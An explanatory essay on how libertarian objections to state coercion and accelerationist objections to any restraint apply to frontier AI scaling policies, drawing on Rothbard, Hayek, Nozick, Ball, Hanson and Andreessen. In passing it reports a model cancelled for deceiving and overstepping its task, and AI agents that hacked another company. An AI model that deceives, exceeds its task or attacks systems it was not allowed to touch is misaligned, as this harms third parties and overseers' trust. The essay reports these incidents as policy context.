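# Libertarian Objections to Coercion and Accelerationist Objections to Restraint in AI Safety Policy

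## What scaling policies are and who objects to them

Companies that build advanced AI sometimes delay a model or cancel its release because they think it is not safe enough, often when no law requires them to. Some opponents of AI regulation approve of these voluntary decisions, but others think delay is a mistake even when no regulation is involved.

In late September 2026, for example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, cancelled the October release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed the company's tests of safety and alignment (whether a system does what its makers intend), including on honesty. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to overstep its task. No regulator appears to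 have asked for the cancellation, which Jackson calls "seemingly unilateral".

At least one conservative outlet approved. RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) presents the episode as a company's own standard working as intended, and is wary of rules that would bind American firms but not Chinese ones. Two weeks earlier, the editors of another conservative outlet had been much less receptive to the idea of slowing down. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) nominates Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, as the most annoying CEO in the country in response to his call for the industry to improve its models more slowly.

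Those two reactions are hard to separate, because Amodei also wanted independent auditors and wanted regulators to let the companies coordinate on safety standards, as Huang and Isaac reported in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. A reader could therefore dislike his proposal for what it asked of government. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* is a clearer example of an objection to delay itself. The essay opposes imposing concrete harms on people alive today for the sake of speculative benefits in the far future. If slower AI does harm people in that way, the harm is the same whether a board of directors or a legislature chose the delay.

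The anti-coercion objection is that AI safety measures are wrong when, and because, the state imposes them by force of law. The anti-restraint objection is that holding AI back is itself wrong, even when a firm does so by choice.

### What a scaling policy commits a company to

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. A scaling policy, also called a safety framework, is a frontier developer's published commitment to match its safeguards to its models' capabilities and, in stronger versions, to stop when safeguards are missing. "Scaling" means training bigger models on more data with more computing power, which is the main way developers have made models more capable.

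Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed in that version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and its online version history lists 26 May 2026 as the effective date of version 3.3 (Anthropic, 2026).

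A scaling policy centers on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. The developer chooses which severe harms to guard against, such as help with biological weapons or automated hacking, and describes what a model would have to be able to do before ordinary precautions were no longer enough for each. It then tests its models. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer must add the stronger safeguards, even if no one has been harmed. Anthropic's 2024 plans for one tier of safeguards included vetting partners who need looser settings, running classifiers (machine-learning models that screen what users type and what the AI answers), and restricting which employees can access the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system and could be stolen.

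OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a convenient example because it has only two thresholds. The company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plan to release the model. Astra was the first model to be rated "Critical", for its skill at hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, explains what the rating means. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover security holes that nobody knew about and work out how to break in through them, even when the targets are well defended and no human directs it along the way. In November OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported.

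All of this happens inside the company. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a committee of the company's own safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and that company leadership makes the final decision. Anthropic's record gives some idea of how self-enforcement works in practice. In a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then changed the interval to six months, on the ground that rushing makes testing worse. That may well be right, but Anthropic was extending a deadline it had itself missed.

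Applying the thresholds also requires judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it conceded that this conclusion was increasingly hard to reach with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

A company can also hold back for reasons its scaling policy does not cover. The reported problems with GPT-6.1 Astra were dishonesty and overreach, which are different from crossing a threshold of dangerous capability. In April 2026, Anthropic amended its policy to clarify that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks appropriate, even where the policy does not require it.

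### Coercion and restraint

Coercion means making someone act by force or the threat of force or legal penalty. In AI policy, the state is almost always the one that coerces. Angry customers, bad press and nervous investors can greatly change what a company does, but they do not coerce it in this sense.

Restraint means developing or releasing AI more slowly or less widely than one could, no matter who makes that decision. For example, a company that offers a model to fifty vetted customers when it could sell it to everyone is exercising restraint, even if it finished the model on schedule.

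People argue about restraint partly because it is expensive. According to a comment that Willison (2026) posted in June, developers recoup a significant fraction of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay shortens the period when the model earns most. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It did so after its AI agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face, and after early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

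Coercion and restraint vary independently, and the year 2026 offers examples of most of the combinations.

A company can restrain itself voluntarily. In April Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the model could find "tens of thousands" of software vulnerabilities, while the last model Anthropic had released publicly found about 500 in open-source software. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* warns that no regulator had the authority to make Anthropic hold the model back, and no government could have stopped a release.

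The state can also force a company to hold back. In mid-June the US government put export controls on Fable, a version of Mythos with added guardrails that Anthropic had already released. It lifted them on 30 June after Anthropic altered the model's safety protections, according to The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, says the Commerce Department "strong-armed" the company.

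A government could also use coercion to remove restraint, by ordering a developer to release a model it would rather keep back or to drop its limits on how customers use one. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which came before the export controls, raised this possibility.

The remaining combination is the usual one for software, where a company releases its product as fast and as widely as it can and nobody interferes.

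Restraint can be voluntary even when it involves other parties. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, separates individual restraint, which one developer can practise without anyone else's help, from collective restraint, in which several slow down because of their dealings with each other or with an outside body such as a regulator. Individual restraint includes "burning a lead", in which a developer ahead of its rivals spends the time it has gained on safety work, and dropping out of the race, which means falling behind. Collective restraint can be voluntary or coerced. If five companies sign a pact to go slower, they do so voluntarily as long as no penalty backs it, whereas a statute requiring the same pace would coerce them.

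### The two groups of critics

The people who press the anti-coercion objection are mostly libertarians and free-market policy writers. When Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want a spokesman for the view that government should not regulate advanced AI, they turn to Adam Thierer, a long-standing advocate of permissionless innovation, the doctrine that the law should allow new technologies by default, with no prior approval from public authorities. The libertarian magazine Reason has given the cause a good deal of room. Reason's *Strangling AI One State at a Time* quotes Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, on California privacy rules that he thinks force companies across the country to re-engineer their products. The best-connected critic of AI regulation is probably David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026.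 He accuses Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American office that issues driving licences and is a byword for queues, as Kahn (2026) relates in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

Some people close to this group want very little law but don't object to a company holding back. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) grants that if Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic claims, simply releasing it would be irresponsible. Dean W. Ball, a frequent critic of AI regulation, signed a public letter in favour of "pacing", which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. In a remark that Zvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball says the slowdown he has in mind is temporary and would still leave progress much faster than today's.

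Accelerationists object to restraint. Their name comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022 and holds that technological progress, above all in AI, should go faster. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who first posted under the name Beff Jezos. A related view, techno-optimism, holds that technology is the main source of human good. Its most widely read text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in 2023 by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Other people reach a similar conclusion about pace without sharing these philosophies. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that President Trump has rejected slowing down significantly because he thinks the United States would surrender its lead over China.

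The groups overlap. Andreessen belongs to both, since he has loudly opposed AI regulation and praised speed. Other people make neither objection. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra but worries that a private company made the decision, which amounts to a request for more coercion. Carlsmith would ban AI development that might kill everyone unless a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards.

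### Restraint before compulsion

The difference between the objections matters especially for scaling policies because they began as voluntary restraint. Anthropic wrote its policy when no law required one, though it hoped others would copy it and described its approach to risk as "exportable". Other developers then wrote their own. According to GovAI, such safety frameworks have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

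OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what current law requires. Its separate Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, explains how the company's practices line up with the law in California and Europe. A few days later, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called for a federal statute that would require developers to publish safety frameworks and impose enforceable consequences for breaking rules on transparency, reporting and safety. The most capable models would also have to go through a government evaluation before release, but the evaluators could only recommend changes, and the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

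Critics who object only to coercion had no reason to oppose Anthropic's 2023 policy, which was voluntary. They would have started to object when a legislature required companies to have one. The policy's promise to pause, among other things, gave critics of restraint grounds to object on the day it came out.

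## The objection to coercion and where it stops

Libertarians did not have to object to Anthropic's 2023 policy because their central principle, usually called the non-aggression principle, is about force. Its best-known defender was Murray Rothbard, an American economist who thought the market could replace the state altogether. In *Bet On It Book Club*, the economist Bryan Caplan discusses Rothbard's *For a New Liberty* and summarizes the principle as a ban on starting or threatening violence against another person or his property. Caplan says children learn the principle early, as the rule that the kid who punches first is in the wrong. Rothbard was unusual in holding governments to the same rule.

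The principle has to cover property to apply to AI, because the state regulates what a company does with its chips, code and model weights, and nobody proposes using physical force against the engineers. A Mises Institute article derives the ban on aggression from the claims that people own themselves and that they come to own unowned things by being the first to use them. A critic who thinks companies had no right to take the writing they trained their models on could reject the objection at this step, because Rothbard protects only justly held property.

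### The argument in steps

Two other writers fill in what Rothbard's axiom leaves open. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, gave an account of what coercion is in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). Thierer, in the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, says who has to prove that a technology is dangerous. Together their claims make an argument against AI safety law:

1. By Rothbard's axiom, no person or group may start using force, or threaten to, against someone else's person or justly held property.
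2. Rothbard allows the state no exemption.
3. On Hayek's account, people who threaten someone with harm to make him act as they wish are coercing him, even if he still has a choice. A law with a penalty does this.
4. A developer that trains a model on its own computers, with staff who agreed to the work, has not used force on anyone. Thierer adds that those who expect serious harm from an invention must make a compelling case.
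5. Where they have not made one, the state does wrong if it forces the developer to slow down, to seek permission or to keep a model back.

Hayek explains why a fine counts as coercion. *Hayek's Conception of Freedom* quotes him as saying that a coerced person still decides what to do, but that the coercer has manipulated the alternatives so that the conduct the coercer wants is the least painful. The state therefore coerces a developer when it threatens a ruinous fine for releasing an untested model, even though the developer is physically able to release it.

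The argument covers licences as well as ordinary statutes, because a licensing scheme lets the state punish a company for releasing a model without permission even if the model never hurts anyone. Thierer also opposes licences more directly than any other policy. He calls the rival view the "precautionary principle" and defines it as the belief that the law should hold back innovations until their developers can prove they will do no harm.

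Threats also count as coercion. An official who privately warns a company to change its product or face export controls has coerced it even if he never signs an order. *No One Believes in the Non-Aggression Principle*, a hostile account by judgesabo, quotes an encyclopedia entry that says most proponents let people respond to a threat of force as they would to force itself. By the same reasoning, the state may not order a reluctant company to release a model, since the order would be backed by the same penalties.

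Rothbard, Hayek and Thierer would not all have accepted the full list. In a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* reprinted by the Mises Institute, Rothbard calls Hayek's definition of coercion fuzzy and limits his own to physical violence and the threat of it. Hayek's definition was broader, and in a line quoted by C4SS, a market-anarchist think tank, he called the threat of force the most important form of coercion but not the only one. He was also more lenient towards the state. According to another Mises Institute article, even a tax can be consistent with freedom in Hayek's sense, as long as people know in advance from a general law what they will owe. Rothbard rejected taxation even on those terms.

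The disagreement affects how libertarians would judge AI laws. A follower of Rothbard would condemn both a statute that set out in advance what every large developer had to publish and an official who bargained privately with one company. A follower of Hayek could probably tolerate the statute but still object to the private bargaining.

Thierer's position is milder still. He writes in *Evasive Entrepreneurs* (2020) that the law should generally treat innovators as "innocent until proven guilty" (passage reprinted in *Quotation of the Day*, 2025). He accepts that regulators can sometimes overcome that presumption, and he told Jared Meyer in an interview that restrictions should generally be a last resort.

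### What a company does with its own model

The objection to coercion does not apply to a company that withholds its own model. Robert Nozick, the Harvard philosopher who defended a minimal state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), bases his argument on negative rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that such rights specify what others may not do to a person, not what they must do for him. When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, the people who wanted to use it had no right to it, so on Nozick's view Anthropic did not violate anyone's rights.

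Nozick thought people should be free to act against their own interests. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he says that someone may do anything to himself unless he has taken on an obligation to a third party. For an AI company, the obvious obligations of this kind are contracts. If customers had paid in advance for Mythos, they could have claimed breach of contract, and a court could have ordered a refund without a libertarian like Nozick objecting.

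Hayek's wider definition of coercion might also cover a narrow set of cases. He thought the owner of the only spring in an oasis could coerce people who needed the water. A company with the only model able to protect hospitals from hackers might be in a similar position if it threatened to cut them off unless they obeyed. But a company that keeps a model from everybody is not trying to steer anyone's conduct. Hamowy attacked the definition in *Hayek's Concept of Freedom*. Hayek answered in *Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique* that he had never meant coercion to include every case where one person changes another's circumstances to get some benefit out of him.

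### Having a right and being right

A libertarian can defend someone's right to make a decision without approving of the decision. In "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that people can have a right to do things that are wrong. The two judgments are compatible because calling an act wrong concerns what the person doing it ought to do, while calling it his right concerns what everyone else ought to do, which is to leave him alone.

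A Pomona College outline of the article distinguishes Waldron's weaker claim, that there can be rights to do wrong, from the stronger claim that the nature of rights guarantees them. The libertarian needs only the weaker claim. FEE, a libertarian education foundation, describes a class in which a student brought up the Westboro Baptist Church, which holds hateful protests. One can find the church's message immoral and still think it wrong to imprison its members for it.

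A libertarian can therefore call Anthropic foolish for holding Mythos back, urge its customers to go elsewhere, and still oppose any law that would have forced it to release the model. He can take the same attitude toward a company he thinks is moving too fast, at least until its haste endangers other people.

Philosophers disagree about why anyone should have a right to act wrongly. Ori Herstein, in *Defending the Right to Do Wrong*, bases it mainly on personal autonomy, arguing that people can shape their own lives only if some of their bad choices are protected. *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) replies that people can develop their characters by choosing among permissible options. Either way, autonomy is an awkward basis for defending a corporation, which has no life of its own to shape. A better defense of Anthropic's decision would start from the property and contracts of the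 company's owners.

Nozick reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In a late book, he divided ethics into layers and held that a society may enforce only the first, a set of negative rights he called the ethics of respect. On that view, a developer might have a moral duty to be careful with a dangerous invention or to share a useful one, but the state could not legitimately enforce either duty.

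### Rights, results and other values

Many opponents of AI regulation care little about natural rights and oppose regulation because they expect it to turn out badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hayek and Milton Friedman, the economists often credited with Nozick's libertarianism, did not support natural rights theory. Thierer rests much of his case on results, warning that precautionary policy threatens technological progress and long-run prosperity. The economist John Cochrane also argues from results. *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a forum summary of his views, reports that he expects large productivity gains and would rely on competition and the rule of law instead of pre-emptive rules.

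The two camps would respond differently to a regulation that worked. If a licensing scheme could reliably prevent a mass poisoning at a small cost to developers, a critic who cares about results should drop his objection. Nozick's starting point makes the objection much harder to drop, because he denies that a benefit to some people can outweigh a sacrifice imposed on others. He thought nobody may do certain things to a person, even to achieve the best outcome for society.

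The camps can also disagree about voluntary restraint. Someone who opposes regulation because slow AI development deprives people of economic growth and medical treatments also has reason to oppose voluntary delay. Thierer writes that "living in constant fear of worst-case scenarios", and basing public policy on them, means that the best cases never come about. His point about fear could apply to companies as well as legislatures, but his recommendations are for government. A Mercatus Center paper recommends that "every policymaker" make permissionless innovation a guiding star, and makes no comparable recommendation to chief executives.

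Even someone who judges everything by results also has good reason to worry less about a company's caution than about caution required by law. If Anthropic is too careful, OpenAI can sell a similar product, and the public can see which company judged better. A statute that is too strict binds both companies, so nobody can make that comparison.

A "thin" libertarian has no view, as a libertarian, on how people should use their freedom. A "thick" libertarian thinks a commitment to liberty belongs with other values, such as a love of invention, a distrust of big business or a respect for inherited ways of life, and also judges uncoerced conduct by those values. One who loves invention may criticize a company for not releasing a finished model, while one who distrusts big business may be glad that the company isn't releasing a powerful new product widely.

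These extra values can be hard to see because people with different ones often vote the same way. Hayek remarked in *Why I am Not a Conservative* that people who cherish freedom frequently find themselves on the same side as people who habitually resist change. The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* expresses distrust of both AI and the state. The essay calls it a paradox that the power to slow AI down lies with governments and transnational institutions, whose conduct during Covid gave the writer little confidence that they would use it sparingly or give it back. For someone with both concerns, a company that slows down voluntarily offers caution without that danger.

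### Nozick on risky acts

The doubtful step in the libertarian argument is the claim that a developer has not used force on anyone. This may be true on the day the developer releases a model, even if the release puts other people in serious danger. Nozick dealt with the general problem of risk in the chapter "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk" of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. A review in Reason, also titled *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, calls it the central chapter of the book's first part but describes the theory there as only partly developed.

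Nozick imagines a line around each person that marks the area his rights protect. Others may cross the line if he consents. Without his consent, a society could forbid them to cross it or let them cross as long as they compensate him. Full compensation, in Nozick's sense, leaves the victim no worse off than if nobody had crossed the line. A society forbids an act if it penalises the offender in addition to making him pay compensation.

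Paying compensation is often too weak a deterrent, because some offenders get away. Nozick puts this in a formula. Let *p* be the probability that an offender gets caught, *G* his gain from the act, *C* the compensation he would owe, *D* the distress of arrest and trial, and *E* the financial cost of catching and trying him. Deterrence looks poor when

*p* × (*C* + *D* + *E*) < (1 − *p*) × *G*

For example, suppose an offender gains 100 from an act, loses 500 if the authorities catch him, and has a one in ten chance of being caught. His expected gain is 90 and his expected loss is 50, so on average he comes out ahead. To deter him, society has to add a penalty, which means forbidding the act.

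Nozick then asks whether people must wait for harm before they act. His example is a person who punishes wrongdoers himself instead of hiring one of the protection agencies that, in Nozick's story, sell security before there is a state. He may punish an innocent person, who may be dead by the time anybody checks. Nozick thinks that some probability of this harm, short of certainty, must be high enough to justify an agency in stopping him until it has found out the facts. Advocates of testing AI models before release likewise want the developer to wait until someone has checked. But Nozick was writing about private justice, so they would still have to show that releasing an untested model is dangerous in the relevant way.

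Nozick also held that those who prohibit a risky activity must compensate the people whom the prohibition disadvantages (quoted in Warren, 2026, *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*). If that holds for AI, a government that blocked a model as a precaution could owe its developer money, though a company that blocks its own model has no claim to compensation. Nozick admitted that he had not fully worked out the principle and was not "completely comfortable" relying on it.

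Warren thinks the whole attempt fails. Nozick would let the dominant protection agency forbid methods of enforcement merely because it lacked information about their reliability, so in practice fear could be enough to justify a ban. Rothbard had already objected in 1977 that once people may use force against "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit". His worry is serious for AI, since no developer can prove that a new model is harmless, and a regulator who demanded proof could block everything. But refusing to act on risk at all means waiting until people have been harmed, and very few libertarians will want to defend that when a single accident could kill thousands.

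Libertarians can judge some cases without deciding how much danger justifies a ban, because the violation has already happened. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, for example, they violated that company's rights, so a libertarian can say that OpenAI owes it compensation.

### Dean Ball's exception

Dean Ball's essay *Before Leviathan Wakes* shows a critic of regulation finding the limit of his own objection. Ball describes himself as a classical liberal, "in most ways that matter for policy, a libertarian", and also as a conservative who is suspicious of grand projects to remake the world, libertarian ones included. He says that he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation". He is against new laws on algorithmic discrimination, pricing and addiction, official rules about misinformation, most regulation of how businesses and consumers use AI, and pauses or bans on development. (The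 pacing letter he signed does not contradict this, because pacing does not halt development.)

Ball makes an exception for state management of potential catastrophic risks. He means extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing advanced AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants. He expects biological weapons to become a real problem soon. He leaves out the possibility that AI itself will set out to kill or enslave humanity, which he doubts.

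Ball gives four reasons. Large-scale death and destruction are bad, and national defence is one of the main purposes of having a state. Market incentives are also too weak. He imagines someone using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when the company is worth about $800 billion. A lawsuit could take everything Anthropic has and still leave most of the damage unpaid. This is also a problem for Nozick's formula, because a bankrupt company cannot pay the compensation that was supposed to deter it. Once the damage exceeds what the company is worth, further damage adds nothing to what it expects to lose.

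Ball thinks the most important reason may be that the state will step in whatever libertarians say. He fears that once security officials understand what frontier AI can do, they will try to keep it for themselves and whomever they consider worthy. He calls a state monopoly on advanced AI "the ultimate dystopia". In his view, libertarians who deny that catastrophic risks exist can at best briefly delay state intervention. He would rather they helped define a narrow role for the state, with private institutions between it and the developers.

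Not every libertarian could accept Ball's argument. In his example the hacker is the aggressor and Anthropic is not, so a rule that binds Anthropic coerces one party because of what another might do. Nozick's argument for stopping dangerous people does not by itself justify such a rule, because it concerns restraining the person who might do the harm. Ball relies mainly on predictions about consequences to justify the rule. A strict follower of Rothbard could accept every prediction and still think the regulation wrong, though he would then have to explain how he would prevent the monopoly that Ball fears. The export controls on Fable in June 2026 suggest that the fear is reasonable.

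### Robin Hanson on pause regulation

In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, the economist Robin Hanson objects more narrowly to strong global rules meant to stop powerful AIs from escaping human control. He argues almost entirely from results. He thinks the word "pause" is misleading because the rules would last as long as regulators stayed worried, which could be a very long time, since nobody seems close to a dramatic improvement in controlling AI. He has previously suggested liability rules as an alternative, according to *Foom Liability*.

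Hanson's main argument is that AI regulation would have to keep expanding as AI gets cheaper. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a plausible range of threefold to thirtyfold. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three years. Regulators who began with a few giant companies would soon have to watch a great many smaller ones, and then ordinary chips and data centres too. Because no sharp boundary separates AI from other software, the regulation would have no clear stopping point. The estimate is better evidence about who can use a powerful model than about who can train one, so a regime that watched only the training of new models might not have to expand as soon as he suggests.

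Some proposals would cover only the most powerful systems and drop older ones as the frontier moves on. Hanson replies that if the rules held the frontier back, more and more groups would catch up and be subject to them. Enforcement would have to reach so many countries that it would amount to a world government, whereas existing global regulators can mostly only scold or nudge. He adds that regulation has worked best against concrete problems in stable industries, while AI regulation would address a vague fear in a field that changes constantly.

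Even so, Hanson does not rule out regulation. He accepts that a bad enough problem can justify unreliable and damaging remedies, and says the key question is how bad this one is. One commenter replied that haste is already making companies careless, and that nearly half the risk of an unregulated race comes from foolish mistakes. If so, a slower pace could reduce the danger even without a breakthrough in controlling AI.

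Nearly all of Hanson's points concern regulators and would not apply to a company that slowed down by choice. The exception is his argument, in a note added on 9 September, that people mostly learn to control things by working with examples of them, so it would be hard to learn much about controlling powerful AI by preventing it from existing for a while. If every leading developer voluntarily stopped training, their researchers would also have no new systems to learn from. The argument applies much less to a company that finishes a model and withholds it from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos, because its researchers can still study the model.

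## The objection to restraint and how far it reaches

Andreessen objects to slowing AI development whether or not anyone is forced to slow down. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". When Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, a libertarian only had to ask whether officials had threatened the company, while someone who accepted Andreessen's argument would also have to ask how many people might die without access to the model.

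The manifesto is more than 5,000 words long. Many of its sentences begin "We believe", and Andreessen rarely connects one belief to the next. The founding text of effective accelerationism, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), is a set of point-form notes that Verdon, as Beff Jezos, wrote with a pseudonymous co-author called bayeslord. Together the two texts supply three premises for the claim that holding AI back is wrong: growth through technology is the source of human good, a death that faster AI would have prevented counts as a killing, and intelligence and energy use ought to expand because the universe tends that way. Both texts attack the state elsewhere, but none of these premises is about the state, so each applies as much to a company's delay as to a government's.

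### Growth and who pays for delay

Andreessen believes that "everything good is downstream of growth". He names population, natural resources and technology as its only sources. Since rich countries are losing population and the use of resources has limits, he concludes that only technology can keep growth going forever. He thinks that without growth, people start fighting over what already exists. According to the notes published as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he had made the same point earlier that year in an online conversation with Verdon, bayeslord and others, where he blamed stagnation since the 1970s for driving politics crazy.

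The manifesto also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value and everyone else gets the rest. Andreessen takes this as proof that innovation is philanthropic. If the estimate holds for AI, a company that postpones a model loses $2 for every $98 that other people lose. A critic can think the delay was wrong because others lost so much, without claiming that the company violated anyone's rights.

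But harms can spread to strangers just as benefits do. The cyberattack that Ball imagined would have cost far more than Anthropic could pay. A developer that ignores most of the good its model does for strangers can also ignore most of the damage, so Nordhaus's figure is no reason to think that companies are too slow on balance.

The growth premise also doesn't establish how much is lost through a particular delay. Andreessen writes that societies, like sharks, "grow or die", as if any slowing were the start of a halt. But a company that releases a model three months late mostly postpones its benefits. Even if everything good does come from growth, three months of testing may be worth the delay.

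### Whether delay kills

Andreessen's examples of deaths that AI could prevent include car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. His manifesto objects to "any deceleration", with no exception for a company's own choice to slow down. The next sentence refers to AI that was "prevented from existing", which does suggest interference from outside. 404 Media's headline presented the manifesto as claiming that AI regulation is a form of murder, which makes the objection sound like an ordinary complaint about government.

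Delay can certainly lead to deaths. Andreessen's best historical example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the country did not build them. Andreessen thinks the failure to build civilian reactors on a large scale was perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. He may well be right that people died as a result, since the alternative was often coal, which pollutes the air. But he blames ideas that "effectively outlawed fission", so the example is mainly evidence of what legal restrictions can do, because a company that chooses not to build a reactor doesn't stop its competitors from building theirs.

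Andreessen can call such deaths murder only if he treats failing to save someone as equivalent to killing him. Law and ordinary morality mostly distinguish the two. A stranger who doesn't pull a drowning man from a lake is not a murderer, though a lifeguard on duty may be guilty of a crime because he has taken on an obligation to help.

Some philosophers think the distinction between killing and letting die matters very little. In "Active and Passive Euthanasia" (1975), James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with a man who means to do the same, finds the boy already drowning, and watches. Rachels thought the second man was no better than the first. But both men wanted the boy dead. A company that spends another three months testing a model does not want anyone to die, and may be waiting because it is afraid of killing people. At worst it resembles an overcautious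 doctor, whom few people would call a murderer.

The premise also needs a duty to build, which Nozick's negative rights can't supply. If a company that pauses is a murderer because someone dies waiting for a cure, the same reasoning applies to the engineers who never joined it, the investors who put their money elsewhere, and Andreessen's own firm for the money it did not put into medical AI. The word "murderer" then no longer singles out the company that paused.

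One possible answer is that a company with a finished model can save people with almost no sacrifice, like a passer-by wading into a shallow pond. This is a good answer for some withheld models, but it hardly applies to OpenAI's pause in training in August 2026, when there was no finished model to release, or to GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed the company's own tests.

Verdon, at least, is willing to tell people what to do with their own resources, even when no government is involved. Mother Jones quotes his account as calling charity "a waste" because a charity does not grow by itself as a corporation does. He would rather people invested in start-ups.

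Releasing AI too quickly can also kill people, and Andreessen leaves those deaths out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would save 2,000 lives a month, but releasing it untested carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 30 million people. Six months of testing would cut that chance to 1 in 2,000. The delay would lose 6 × 2,000 = 12,000 lives but save (1/1,000 − 1/2,000) × 30,000,000 = 15,000 on average, so the company should wait. If testing cut the chance only to 3 in 4,000, the delay would save 7,500 lives on average, and the company should release the model at once.

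More generally, let *L* be the lives the model would save each month, *t* the months of delay, *H* the number of people a disaster would kill, and *p*₀ and *p*ₜ the chances of disaster without and with the delay. Counting lives alone, waiting is better when

(*p*₀ − *p*ₜ) × *H* > *L* × *t*

Someone who thinks letting people die is as bad as killing them has to count both sides of this inequality, so he cannot condemn every delay in advance. Someone who thinks killing is worse has even more reason for caution, since releasing a dangerous model is something the company does. Andreessen could still object to all delay if he thought there was hardly any danger for testing to reduce, and he seems to think so. He lists "existential risk" among the ideas that have demoralized society, and he promises to explain to people who hold such ideas that their fears are unwarranted. His disagreement with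 a cautious company is then about the probability of a disaster, which he cannot settle by calling delay murder.

Taken literally, the premise would also undermine Andreessen's defence of free markets. Every libertarian who accepts a state wants it to stop murderers. If withholding a life-saving model were murder, the state could order the company to release it, even though the model is the company's property. Andreessen does not propose this. He plans to persuade people that they are mistaken, which would not be an adequate response to murder, so it makes more sense to read "murder" as an exaggerated way of calling delay a serious wrong.

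### The will of the universe

Jezos and bayeslord begin with the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", a process in which matter rearranges itself to extract more energy from its surroundings. According to them, the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter has captured more free energy (energy that can do work) and turned it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Living things that copy themselves are good at this, so evolution is a special case of the process. Intelligence speeds it up by finding patterns that lead to more resources. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" made of many agents, and capitalism, which steers resources toward the useful meta-organisms, as another form of intelligence. They conclude that people should help the process go faster, following the "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilizations that use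 more energy.

The conclusion does not follow, because the premises only describe what tends to happen, and a tendency is not by itself a reason to help. One reader illustrated this in a comment under the notes with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will provide nutrients for younger living things. It is also unclear why a process driven by thermodynamics should need help from Anthropic.

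Andreessen wants something similar but doesn't base his case on physics. He would put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity", raising everyone's energy use a thousandfold along the way. But he justifies this by its benefits to people, such as warmth, safety and goods as cheap as pencils. Jezos and bayeslord say they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expect intelligence to leave biology behind in order to spread to the stars.

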